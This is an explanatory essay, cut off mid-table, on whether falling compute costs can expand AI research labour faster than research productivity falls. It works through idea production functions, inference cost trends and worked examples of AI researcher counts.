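# Can falling compute costs expand research labour faster than productivity grows?

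## What research labour and research productivity mean in growth models

Economists who study long-run growth treat technology as something people produce. Researchers find new ideas, and each idea changes how hard the next ones are to find. A small family of equations describes this process. AI forecasters have adopted these equations because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI.

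A laboratory that wants faster progress can hire people, run more copies of an AI researcher (each copy is one running instance of a model), or get more out of each researcher it already has, human or AI. Hiring and copying both add *research labour*, the amount of research work done per year. Adding human and AI work together requires a common unit, the human-equivalent researcher, which is the quantity of AI work that replaces one full-time human researcher on a stated set of tasks. The tasks have to be stated because a model might do the work of many programmers but none of the work of a lab technician. Getting more out of each researcher raises *research productivity*, the proportional advance in technology per unit of research labour.

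Two accounts of how AI would speed up research differ on whether research labour or research productivity matters more. In the labour-expansion account, research speeds up mainly because falling costs and rising spending let more copies of AI systems run. In the recursive-speedup account, the main cause is that AI raises the output of each researcher, including those who build the next AI.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a "country of geniuses", which would expand research labour. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, summarises this as millions of independent agents that people can send off to do projects. The growth economist Charles Jones leaves open both an expansion of research labour and a rise in research productivity. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), he raises the possibility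 that AI could "augment or even replace people as researchers".

### The idea production function

Paul Romer's model of 1990 makes the growth rate of ideas equal to the number of researchers multiplied by their efficiency. If the number of researchers doubles, growth doubles, and it stays doubled. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this "scale effect" does not fit the record of the industrialised economies, and he modified the model so that it would. The modified equation, in the notation now usual, is the idea production function:

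dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount research adds to it per year, and R is research labour. The constant δ sets how much a given amount of research yields.

The duplication exponent λ determines how much progress increases when more research is done at the same time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the usual case, where λ is below 1, the stepping-on-toes effect, in which researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work and lose effort to coordination. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour gives about 1.4 times the progress.

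The difficulty exponent β governs how fast advances get harder as technology improves, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. With β between 0 and 1, old knowledge still helps researchers make new knowledge, so the same labour adds more to A each year. But these additions grow more slowly than A itself, so the *percentage* growth rate falls. With β above 1, even the absolute additions shrink for the same labour. Romer's model is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0, in which advances do not get harder.

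What this implies for growth takes two lines of algebra. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

For g_A to stay constant, the rise in R^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). The labour term grows at λ times g_R, the growth rate of research labour, and the technology term shrinks at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_R / g_A = β/λ = 1/r, where r = λ/β

(Growth rates in formulas like these are in log points, that is, natural logarithms, which add up where the underlying factors multiply. Something that triples in a year grows by 1.10 log points.)

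The ratio r is the return to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring r, notes that when technology and research input both grow exponentially, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. Cumulative research input then grows at the same rate as research input, so r is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

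If r is below 1, research labour has to grow faster than technology to keep technology growing at a steady rate. If r = 0.3 and λ = 1, for example, β is 3.33 and labour has to grow 3.3 times as fast as technology, so 3% annual growth in technology requires 10% annual growth in labour. After twenty years, the field has 7.4 times the researchers and 1.8 times the technology. Technology is still growing at 3% a year, but research productivity, the percentage growth in technology per researcher, has fallen by a factor of 7.4.

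The same numbers show why it matters whether a laboratory adds labour once or keeps adding it.

- If labour stops growing, technology growth drops from 3% to 1.5% within ten years and to 0.75% after thirty. It never quite reaches zero.
- If labour doubles overnight and then goes on growing at 10%, technology growth jumps to 6% and sinks back, to about 3.7% after ten years. The lasting gain is a level of technology 23% higher (2^0.3) than it would have been.
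- If labour starts growing at 20% a year and keeps that up, technology growth climbs towards 6% and stays there.

So a laboratory that buys one large block of computing and fills it with copies raises the level of technology permanently but its growth rate only temporarily.

This model is rather pessimistic about growth that relies on human researchers. Long-run growth equals r times the growth rate of research labour, and if only people do research, population growth eventually limits that rate. Jones estimates that US growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because education rose, the economy put talent to better use, and a growing share of the world's effort went into research. That share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep raising growth indefinitely. Growth theorists are interested in AI copies largely because the copies would be researchers whose number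 does not depend on births.

### Three quantities that share the name "productivity"

Whether research labour can grow faster than "productivity" depends on what "productivity" means, and writers on AI use the word in at least three senses.

One meaning of productivity is ideas per researcher, which is research productivity proper. In the notation above it is g_A/R, or δ R^(λ−1) A^(−β). It can fall because of crowding (through λ) or difficulty (through β), and it can rise if δ rises. On a steady growth path it falls as fast as labour rises, so labour outgrows it whenever the workforce is growing. The informative comparison is between the growth of labour and the decline of research productivity, because progress speeds up only when labour grows faster than research productivity falls.

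Productivity can also mean the level of technology, A, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the amount of AI work done per unit of computing. With this meaning, the steady-growth ratio gives a real threshold at r = 1. Labour has to grow faster than technology when r is below 1, and technology grows faster when r is above 1.

Productivity can also mean economy-wide productivity, the output of a whole economy per unit of input. Technology raises this only as firms adopt it, and adoption may take decades and may go badly.

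Productivity has three meanings in this debate, and switching between them can produce almost any answer. Growth models in which cheaper computing feeds into research, and those in which AI improves itself, compare research labour with the level of technology. Ideas per researcher is the relevant measure for judging whether extra copies can replace better researchers, and for choosing between the labour-expansion and recursive-speedup accounts using evidence of what laboratories produce. Claims about living standards depend on economy-wide productivity.

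The unit of labour also determines whether a gain counts as more labour or higher productivity. Suppose a new model lets each copy do the work of two people where the old one did the work of one. If we count copies, labour has not changed and each copy is twice as productive. If we count human-equivalents, labour has doubled and research productivity has not yet changed. Both descriptions are correct, but in the equation λ reduces the effect of a gain in labour (R), while a gain in δ, such as a better experimental method that everyone can use, has its full effect. Counting human-equivalents is the better default because it avoids mistaking improvements in the AI for improvements in how research works.

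### What the record before AI looks like

The best-known measurements cover research done almost entirely by people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits growth into the effective number of researchers and their research productivity, and tracks both across industries, products and firms. The effective number of researchers rose substantially in nearly every case, while research productivity fell sharply.

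According to EIG, the method estimates the number of effective researchers by dividing total research spending by the average cost of a skilled worker, rather than by counting people. If an industry spends $10 billion a year on research and a skilled worker costs $200,000, it has 50,000 effective researchers, even if it employs 20,000 people and spends the rest on equipment. The measure therefore counts spending on machines and materials as additional researchers.

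Their clearest case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at roughly the same rate, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Research labour was therefore growing as productivity fell for decades before AI systems did any significant research.

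Readers of this result often miss that research labour grew more slowly than chip density. An 18-fold rise in labour is about 4.2 doublings, while density, doubling every two years, doubled about 22 times over some 45 years. Technology therefore grew roughly five times as fast as research labour, so the steady-growth formula puts r for chips at about 5, far above the 0.3 of the worked case. Ideas got harder to find, but each doubling of research effort still yielded about five doublings of density.

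Part of that large number comes from the choice of yardstick. Density counts transistors per unit of *area*. An engineer who measured transistors per unit of length would take the square root of every figure, see half as many doublings, and arrive at an r of about 2.7 from the same history. In general, replacing A by A^k multiplies r by k. A statement such as "r is below 1 in this field" therefore means little until someone says what A measures and why those units matter. For AI there is a natural choice. Ord writes the total amount of AI labour as computing multiplied by the AI's computational efficiency, so that doubling efficiency doubles the workforce that a given stock of chips can support. With A measured in units of that efficiency, r = 1 marks a real boundary, because technology and labour are then in the same currency. (It also means that technology raises research labour, which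 closes a feedback loop.)

A second limitation of the chip record is that steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/β. If λ is 1, difficulty accounts for the whole 18-fold fall in research productivity. If λ is 0.5, crowding accounts for a factor of 4.2 and difficulty for another 4.2. Both values fit the same history of effort and density. The distinction hardly matters for a field that expands gradually, but it matters a great deal for a laboratory that could start ten times as many copies next week, because the immediate gain in speed is tenfold if λ is 1 and about threefold if λ is 0.5.

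For the economy as a whole, research labour seems to have grown faster than productivity on every reading. The share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, according to EIG. To match the rise in that share alone, economy-wide productivity would have had to grow by about 3.5% a year for forty years, and actual growth was far lower. Taken at face value, this implies that r for the whole economy is well below 1.

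There is dispute over how far to take it at face value. EIG reports that Teresa Fort and four co-authors followed more than four decades of firm-level data on research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research than they used to, and turn ideas into growth about as well as before. They attribute slower growth to trends common to all firms, whatever their research. EIG suggests these trends could include slower diffusion of ideas from leading firms, demographic change, and regulation and rent-seeking, but these are EIG's guesses, not findings of the study.

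This objection is strongest against the economy-wide numbers. If slow diffusion holds productivity down, an r computed from economy-wide productivity will be too low, because it reflects slow adoption as well as the results of research. The objection is much weaker against the chip result, which rests on a physical count of transistors that doesn't depend on trends in firm growth. Patents are also a loose measure of ideas, since a firm can file as many patents per dollar as ever while each one advances the technology by a smaller percentage. The reasonable reading is that research productivity did fall in chips, and that low economy-wide values of r are a poor guide to what extra AI researchers would achieve inside a laboratory, though they may be a fair guide to how much those achievements would affect the rest of the economy.

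### Applying the equation to AI

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from Jones's equation and let A stand for algorithmic efficiency in training, which is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. As a simple illustration, they use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half halvings.

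An r of 0.3 cannot describe progress like that, because it would have required more than 31 doublings of research input, an increase of about three billion times. With the value of about 5 for chips, a three- to fourfold increase would have been enough. This only checks orders of magnitude, since a field can depart from steady growth for seven years, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on laboratories having ever more computing as well as more people. But it does rule out applying the economy-wide figure of 0.3 to AI software without further argument.

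That extra computing is hard to represent in a model with a single research input. AI research uses computing in three ways, which Cunningham and colleagues model separately.

*Training compute* creates a model. Together with algorithmic efficiency, it determines the model's capability, meaning which tasks it can do and how well. *Inference compute* runs the finished model. Dividing it by the compute each copy uses gives the number of copies, which is the AI part of the research workforce. Researchers use *experimental compute* to test ideas, for example by training one small model with a proposed change and another without it. Laboratories often use a large part of their compute for such experiments.

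A chip can run experiments or copies of an AI researcher, but not both at once. A laboratory that used all its chips for copies would have many researchers and no computing power to test their ideas. The simple equation omits this tradeoff because R is its only input. It treats doubling the copies as doubling the research effort, even when the amount of experimentation stays the same.

"Efficiency" can refer to training a model or to running it (inference). A discovery that halves the computing needed to train a model of given ability leaves the number of copies unchanged unless it also reduces the computing needed to run the model or frees training chips for inference. Ord's product of computing and efficiency therefore gives a headcount only if it uses inference efficiency, whereas the 700-fold figure is for training.

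Copies of AI researchers also make a measure economists have used for research effort unreliable. Dividing a research budget by the cost of a skilled worker works as long as researchers cost about as much as other skilled workers. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on AI researchers, and the price of their work halves in a year while wages stay the same. The same spending on AI now buys twice as much labour, but the wage-based count does not change. Any extra progress would then appear in the statistics as a rise in research productivity, which the recursive-speedup account predicts, even though the laboratory had only run more copies.

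## How many AI researchers a sum of money buys, and how fast that number grows

A laboratory can count its AI workforce without using wages if it starts from the cost of running the copies. The count follows from an identity:

N = S / (p × c)

N is the number of human-equivalent researchers that the copies supply. S is annual spending on inference for research, p is the price of one computing operation, and c is the number of operations that one human-equivalent research year takes. An AI research year therefore costs p × c, and N is S divided by that cost. To use invented numbers, if a laboratory spends $100 million a year on research inference, a dollar buys 10^18 operations, and a research year takes 10^22 operations, then a research year costs $10,000 and the laboratory has 10,000 human-equivalent researchers.

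The identity is true by definition. It is useful because each term has its own causes and, at least in principle, its own data. Spending rises when investors or customers supply more money, or when managers move money from other uses. The price of an operation falls as chips improve, and it rises if chips, memory or electricity get dearer. The operations needed for a research year fall when inference efficiency improves, so that the same work takes less computing. In log points, the growth of the AI workforce is

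g_N = g_S + g_H + g_E

where g_H is the growth of operations per dollar and g_E is the growth of inference efficiency at a fixed level of ability.

Spending multiplied by operations per dollar is simply the amount of computing, so g_S + g_H is the growth of the computing that runs AI researchers. Another way to write that growth is as the growth of the chip stock plus the growth of the share of it that goes to research inference:

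g_N = g_chips + g_share + g_E

It is easy to mix the two versions by mistake. Adding hardware price gains to the growth of the chip stock counts those gains twice, because cheaper chips are one reason the stock grew. Cunningham and colleagues split the growth of total research spending in the same way, into changes in price and quantity, and warn that no ready-made price index fits AI research.

### Why a laboratory trains a model once and runs it many times

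The identity leaves out the cost of training the model. A laboratory pays that cost once, and each additional copy costs only the computing needed to run it. The same omission would be serious for human researchers, because each one has to be educated separately.

Laboratories commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while running one instance of a model takes only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends in AI. At 30 GPUs per instance, a laboratory that finished a training run on 30,000 GPUs could use the same GPUs to run 1,000 instances.

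Training also changes how much each copy costs to run. Epoch's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that doubling inference compute for a given model doubles output, because it runs twice as many copies. The second is that, for many tasks, a laboratory can use more compute for training and less for inference while keeping performance the same. These assumptions imply that output is proportional to I × T^k, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and k is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute saved by one extra order of magnitude of training compute. Epoch earlier estimated k at around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

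If k is 1, doubling inference compute doubles output, and doubling training compute doubles it again. A company with twice the chips gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each needs half as much computing for the same work. Human organisations can also get more than proportional returns, but only by discovering better methods, because they can't copy a trained employee.

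Laboratories can use extra training to make inference cheaper. They can *overtrain* a small model, which means training it for longer than would be cheapest if training were the only cost, or *distil* a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs. Other techniques use more inference to get by with less training, such as having the model reason step by step, or sampling many answers and checking which is right.

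The trade between training and inference compute usually covers only a few orders of magnitude. Beyond some amount of training, the model stops getting meaningfully better at the task. Epoch also points out that no amount of training lets a model produce an original word with less than about one operation.

Spending more on training can make each copy of an AI researcher cheaper to run, which makes it harder to tell whether copies multiply because costs fall or because spending rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that one to two extra orders of magnitude of training compute save roughly one order of magnitude of inference compute. At that rate, a tenfold larger training budget could make each copy three to ten times cheaper to run. An analyst who looks only at inference would count this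 as an efficiency gain, even though the laboratory paid for it with a bigger training run.

### How fast AI work has become cheaper

Hardware accounts for the smaller part of the fall. The usual figure comes from Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, who found in 2024 that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) treat this as a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given level of performance, which multiplies performance per dollar by 1.43 each year. Tadepalli multiplies it by 1.3. These are growth rates of 0.36 and 0.26 log points a year, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about software.

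To estimate the rest, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They took old prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens, the word fragments companies charge for, that each model read and wrote. Then they estimated how fast the cost fell at a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

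The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the central estimate was a 4.7-fold annual fall, but with 13 observations the 90% interval ran from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. The summary figure of five to ten times a year is therefore based mostly on science and mathematics questions.

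Part of such a fall may come from companies accepting lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues tried to exclude this effect by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of the computing. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues divided out the gain from hardware and attributed the rest, roughly a threefold gain each year, to algorithms. They use "algorithms" broadly, to include better training data, distillation and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the model for each token.

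The open-weight trend is the better guide to a laboratory's internal workforce, because a company running its own model pays for chips and electricity rather than its own list price. If OpenAI halves its margin on a product, AI workers become cheaper for its customers, but OpenAI can't run any more copies of the model for its own research.

The threefold figure still depends heavily on which models and scores are included. Across all the open-weight models on the science questions, including those that were poor value at release, the cost of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the uncertainty interval includes a rise. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A laboratory that assigns simple work to AI may therefore have seen costs fall much less than one that assigns hard work.

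Epoch AI has reported steeper falls. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study, by Ben Cottier and colleagues, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and level of performance. In a later Epoch report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the price of completed work instead of tokens, using the cheapest combination of model and reasoning setting that reached each level of performance. They found that this price had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

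*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall. Zhu built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, from 21,024 posted prices and a scale of ability fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%. The estimate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 log points a year when Zhu treats measurement error differently or leaves out six benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data.

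In Zhu's index, the posted prices of models already on sale fall by only about 7% a year. The index falls mainly because new, more capable models enter at similar prices, so the decline comes in steps. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
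| Cottier and colleagues (Epoch) | Tokens, at equal performance | From 2023 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman (Epoch) | Cheapest route to a level of performance | Since 2023 | about 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, at constant ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 1.7-fold |

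These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Zhu averages over everything on sale, as a national price index must, while the other estimates follow the best value at each level of ability. A laboratory will pick the best value, so the market average probably understates its gains. But this explains only part of the disagreement, because even when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a given level of ability, the price fell 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, still far less than in the other estimates.

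The period measured also seems to matter, since Gundlach and colleagues suggest that estimates starting in 2023 include unusually fast changes at the beginning of a new technology. Even within 2025, the choice of models makes a large difference. For 56 models with usage records, Zhu's index fell sevenfold a year, or about 21-fold when the models were weighted by use. No single rate is very reliable, but a threefold annual gain from software is a defensible middle figure, with the advantage of excluding both hardware and profit margins.

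### Why cheaper tokens need not mean cheaper research

The price of a token affects the price of a research year through the price of a completed task. A completed task costs the price per token, times the tokens used in each attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. A research year costs the price of a task times the number of tasks in the year, plus the cost of checking the work. If the price per token halves but a new model uses four times as many tokens per completed task, the task costs twice as much.

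Ord reports that over seven years, AI models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. If operations per token rose in proportion to size, computing per task rose 400 million-fold. This is an upper bound, since mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Some of this growth is unavoidable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more training doesn't seem to pack more steps into each token.

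For the best models available at each date, the extra tokens have outweighed the fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark with the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They illustrate how this fits with falling prices. If inference gets ten times cheaper, but the next 1% of performance takes a hundred times as much of it, a run at the new record costs ten times more. (Their sample has only five to seven record-holders per benchmark, so the rate is rough.)

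Higher spending per run accounts for much of the improvement on some tests and little on others. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run fixed, performance on the science questions improved at about half the observed rate. Record scores rose only 14% faster than fixed-cost scores on mathematics, and only 12% faster on software.

The number of copies a laboratory can run may therefore fall for the newest model while rising for a fixed level of ability. If the laboratory's spending on research inference grows 2.5-fold a year while the cost of running the newest model grows at least 3-fold, it can run the newest model at least 15% fewer times each year, though each run may accomplish more. Meanwhile, it can do several times as many runs at last year's level of ability. Anyone giving a figure for growth in copies has to specify which kind they mean. The example in the next part holds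 ability fixed.

Direct evidence on the price of completed tasks, which would avoid these complications, is poor. The first version of Zhu's paper, in August 2026, included a result on price per task, which Zhu withdrew in the November 2026 revision. Zhu had token counts for each model from only one date, in July or August 2026, and applied them to every earlier month, so the calculation could not detect changes in a model's own token use. The three series in the revision show annual changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 log points, and every interval includes zero.

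The revision does not contradict Epoch's 13-fold fall in the cost of completed work. Zhu's data can't test that fall because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch's data.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the cost of AI and human labour on the longest tasks that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. AI does these tasks for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that percentage has not risen as models have improved. The cost per task has risen, which Redwood attributes to the tasks getting longer.

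This is the most useful kind of measure for the identity, because a human-equivalent research year is a unit of human working time. But succeeding half the time is a weak standard. If the 3% is the cost of one attempt, each success costs 6% on average, and someone still has to check which attempts succeeded. If checking a result takes a person a tenth as long as producing it would, the checking costs more than the AI.

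### A worked example

Tadepalli estimates that the work a unit of computing does on a fixed set of tasks grows by 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. This is an average that gives half its weight to the threefold algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for inference, and half to three studies of training efficiency. Two of those studies give similar rates, and the third gives almost no growth (0.09 log points). Tadepalli uses training studies for inference as a compromise, because the inference data cover few models and a short period.

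The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use for the growth of experimental compute. If research inference keeps a constant share of this stock, the number of copies of fixed ability grows by

3.3 × 2.5 ≈ 8.3 times a year

or 2.11 log points. The laboratory with 10,000 human-equivalent researchers would have about 83,000 a year later.

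Some of this growth comes from cheaper computing and some from bigger budgets. If operations per dollar improve 1.3-fold a year, a 3.3-fold larger chip stock costs about 2.5 times as much. That leaves the following parts:

- Higher spending contributes 0.93 log points, a factor of 2.5.
- Cheaper hardware contributes 0.26 log points, a factor of 1.3.
- Better inference efficiency contributes 0.92 log points, a factor of 2.5.

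Falling cost therefore accounts for about 56% of the growth and higher spending for about 44%. If budgets stopped growing, the number of copies would still rise 3.25-fold a year, from 10,000 to 32,500 in the first year. With the 1.43-fold hardware gain that Gundlach and colleagues use, the share due to falling cost rises to 60%.

Efficiency is the term that could change this picture most. Tadepalli's range runs from 0.42 to 2.02 log points, or from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year:

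| Efficiency growth per year | Growth in copies | Growth in copies with flat spending | Share due to falling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 8.3-fold | 3.25-fold | 56% |
| 7.5-fold | 25-fold | 9.8-fold | 71% |

Human staff at the leading laboratories grew more slowly than the number of AI copies. Tadepalli cites staff growth of about 2.4-fold a year across AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI. Over two years, 2.4-fold annual growth multiplies staff by about 6, while 8.3-fold annual growth multiplies copies by about 69. Even with flat spending, copies would outgrow staff in the central case, though not in the low one.

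The comparison slightly overstates human research hiring. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, total headcount includes people who do no research. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli, which suggests that much of the leading laboratories' hiring moved researchers between employers.

How much AI copies add to research labour depends as much on their starting share as on their growth rate, and the starting share is much harder to find out. If AI supplies 1% of a laboratory's research labour and people supply the rest, an 8.3-fold rise in copies adds about 7% to the total in the first year. At these rates, AI labour would overtake human labour after about 3.7 years.

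The weakest assumption in the example is that a constant share of research spending goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list no data on this share, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, in which the company said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If the example's other rates applied to OpenAI, its AI coding workforce would have grown almost 300-fold in those six months, mostly through reallocation rather than cheaper computing or a larger budget.

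Growth of that kind can't last long because the share can't exceed 100%. Before a 100-fold rise, it was at most 1%. If it is now 10%, another tenfold rise would use all of OpenAI's research compute and leave none for training or experiments. The growth model treats such a reallocation as a one-time addition of labour that affects growth only temporarily. Anyone who extrapolated from those six months would greatly overestimate how many copies OpenAI could add in the next six.

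### What dearer chips, memory or power would change

The labour-expansion account usually assumes that computing costs keep falling, but the evidence here doesn't settle whether input costs rose in 2026. Rahman's hardware trend dates from 2024, so it can't show whether chip rental, memory or electricity became more expensive in 2026. Zhu's index offers indirect evidence. Its central estimate for January to July 2026 is a rise of 0.05 log points, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. More expensive hardware could produce that result, but so could wider profit margins or a few months without a cheap new model.

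If the price of an operation rose by 30% in a year instead of falling, with flat spending and efficiency growing 2.5-fold, the number of copies would grow 1.9-fold instead of 3.25-fold. It would then grow more slowly than laboratories' staff. To stop the growth, the price would have to rise 2.5-fold in a year.

A price rise would not change the 8.3-fold growth in the number of copies, because the 3.3-fold growth in chips is a quantity, but it would change how much of that growth falling cost explains. If companies installed that many chips at prices 30% higher, they must have spent about 4.3 times as much as the year before. Falling cost would then explain only 31% of the growth in copies, and higher spending 69%. Growth that depends on spending is easier to interrupt, because it lasts only as long as investors and customers keep paying for it.

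Rising rents can also reduce the share of compute that goes to research, because a company that could rent out its chips or use them to serve paying customers gives up more income for each hour a copy spends on research. A company that owns its chips still gives up this income, though it doesn't have to pay the higher rent in cash.

### Agents and human-equivalent researchers

Most published figures for AI workers count agents, meaning running AI systems that each carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic gave a figure of roughly 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that hundreds of millions of agents were coming, and that the computing buildout could support more agents than the United States has workers. Epoch's figure covers all the agents the chips could run across the whole economy, so only a fraction would do AI research.

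*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory will grow from single-digit thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. At 8.3-fold a year, going from 5,000 to 200,000 takes about 21 months, so the forecast is arithmetically possible. But the starting number is a count of human employees. If AI labour began at the equivalent of 500 people, reaching 200,000 at the same rate would take almost three years.

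An agent is a poor unit for these comparisons because it can do much more or much less work than a person. If 30,000 agents never stop, they work as many hours in a year as 131,000 people working 2,000 hours each. But if the agents spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, half of their results are unusable, and a job one person would do takes five agents working together, they do the work of about 6,600 people. These discounts are invented, but none is extreme, and together they reduce the estimate 20-fold.

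A laboratory can also change the number of agents it runs without changing the amount of work they do. If engineers redesign a system so that one agent hands parts of its task to ten others, the count rises from one to eleven. The count falls back to one if a better model then does the whole task alone, even though the laboratory may be getting more done. Counts of agents are useful for planning computing capacity, since every running agent uses some of it, but their growth does not measure growth in research labour.

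We can convert a number of agents into an equivalent number of human researchers only if we know which tasks the agents do, how long a person would take to do them, and how much of the output researchers use. Anthropic has collected part of this information. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. It published only the overall shares, so nobody outside the company can use the ratings to do the conversion.

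## Growth models in which cheaper computing adds researchers

In the labour-expansion account, a growing number of AI copies leads to faster progress if four premises hold: AI can do the research, the cost of a copy keeps falling, spending on copies does not fall by as much, and extra copies add to progress. Research labour then grows as fast as the supply of AI work, far faster than any human population has grown.

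### Objections to the four premises

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, most directly deny the premise that AI can do the research. They divide science into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Progress in their model equals ω × A × S, where A is existing knowledge, S is the number of human scientists, and ω is the product of the productivities at the four stages. More copies of an AI can raise ω but not S, because the model treats human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse and someone has to weigh context and conflicting aims. They assume this rather than show it, expect it to hold for about ten years, and don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire such judgement.

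The premise of falling costs looks safe given the measured price falls, but the simplest models require costs to fall for reasons independent of AI research, and much of the fall comes from that research. In the earlier central case, better inference efficiency, which AI research produces, added over three times as much to the growth in copies as cheaper hardware did. If that research slowed, the efficiency gains would slow too, and the number of copies a laboratory could run on a flat budget might grow only 1.3-fold a year.

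Spending might fall because a laboratory that can get the same work for half the money could keep the difference. Whether it spends less depends on how quickly extra copies lose their value. Suppose a laboratory has almost no human researchers and λ is 0.5, so that progress rises with the square root of the number of copies. If the laboratory adds copies until the last one just pays for itself, halving the price of a copy quadruples the best number of copies and doubles spending. But suppose the copies need something scarce, such as computing for experiments, and 10,000 copies already use all of it. Another copy then adds nothing, so halving the price halves the bill. Cunningham and colleagues add that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit how much computing anyone can buy.

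*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) suggests that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good we get at everything else. This could limit how much extra copies add to progress. More AI can also create work for people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) cites a study of bioscience researchers who spent more time checking data and supervising laboratory robots after AI arrived.

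### Computing that gets cheaper for outside reasons

The simplest model grants all four premises and adds that nothing the researchers discover affects the cost of computing. The number of human-equivalent researchers that AI supplies, N, then grows at a constant rate g_N. If L is the number of human researchers, and the two kinds of labour replace each other perfectly, total research labour is

R = L + N

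Its growth rate is an average of the two growth rates, weighted by AI's share of research labour, s:

g_R = s × g_N + (1 − s) × g_L

As s approaches 1, g_R approaches g_N. To see what technology does in response, take logarithms of g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β) and differentiate with respect to time:

(dg_A/dt) / g_A = λ g_R − β g_A

Technology growth speeds up as long as λ g_R is larger than β g_A. But faster growth also raises β g_A, until the two terms meet at the steady rate derived earlier,

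g_A = r × g_R

and growth stays there, higher than before and constant. There is no explosion in this model even if r is very large, because A never affects N.

This result requires β to be above zero, and some economists dispute that it is. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 for the US economy. According to Almeida and colleagues, Klüppel and Knott (2023) used a more direct measure and found no sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Their estimates correspond to a β slightly below zero. With a negative β, a steady increase in copies makes technology growth rise without limit.

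Growth can look explosive as it moves toward its new rate. Suppose a laboratory always has 1,000 human researchers, and its AI initially does the work of 10 more, an amount that triples every year.

| Year | AI equivalents | Total research labour | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,010 | |
| 1 | 30 | 1,030 | 2% |
| 2 | 90 | 1,090 | 6% |
| 3 | 270 | 1,270 | 17% |
| 4 | 810 | 1,810 | 43% |
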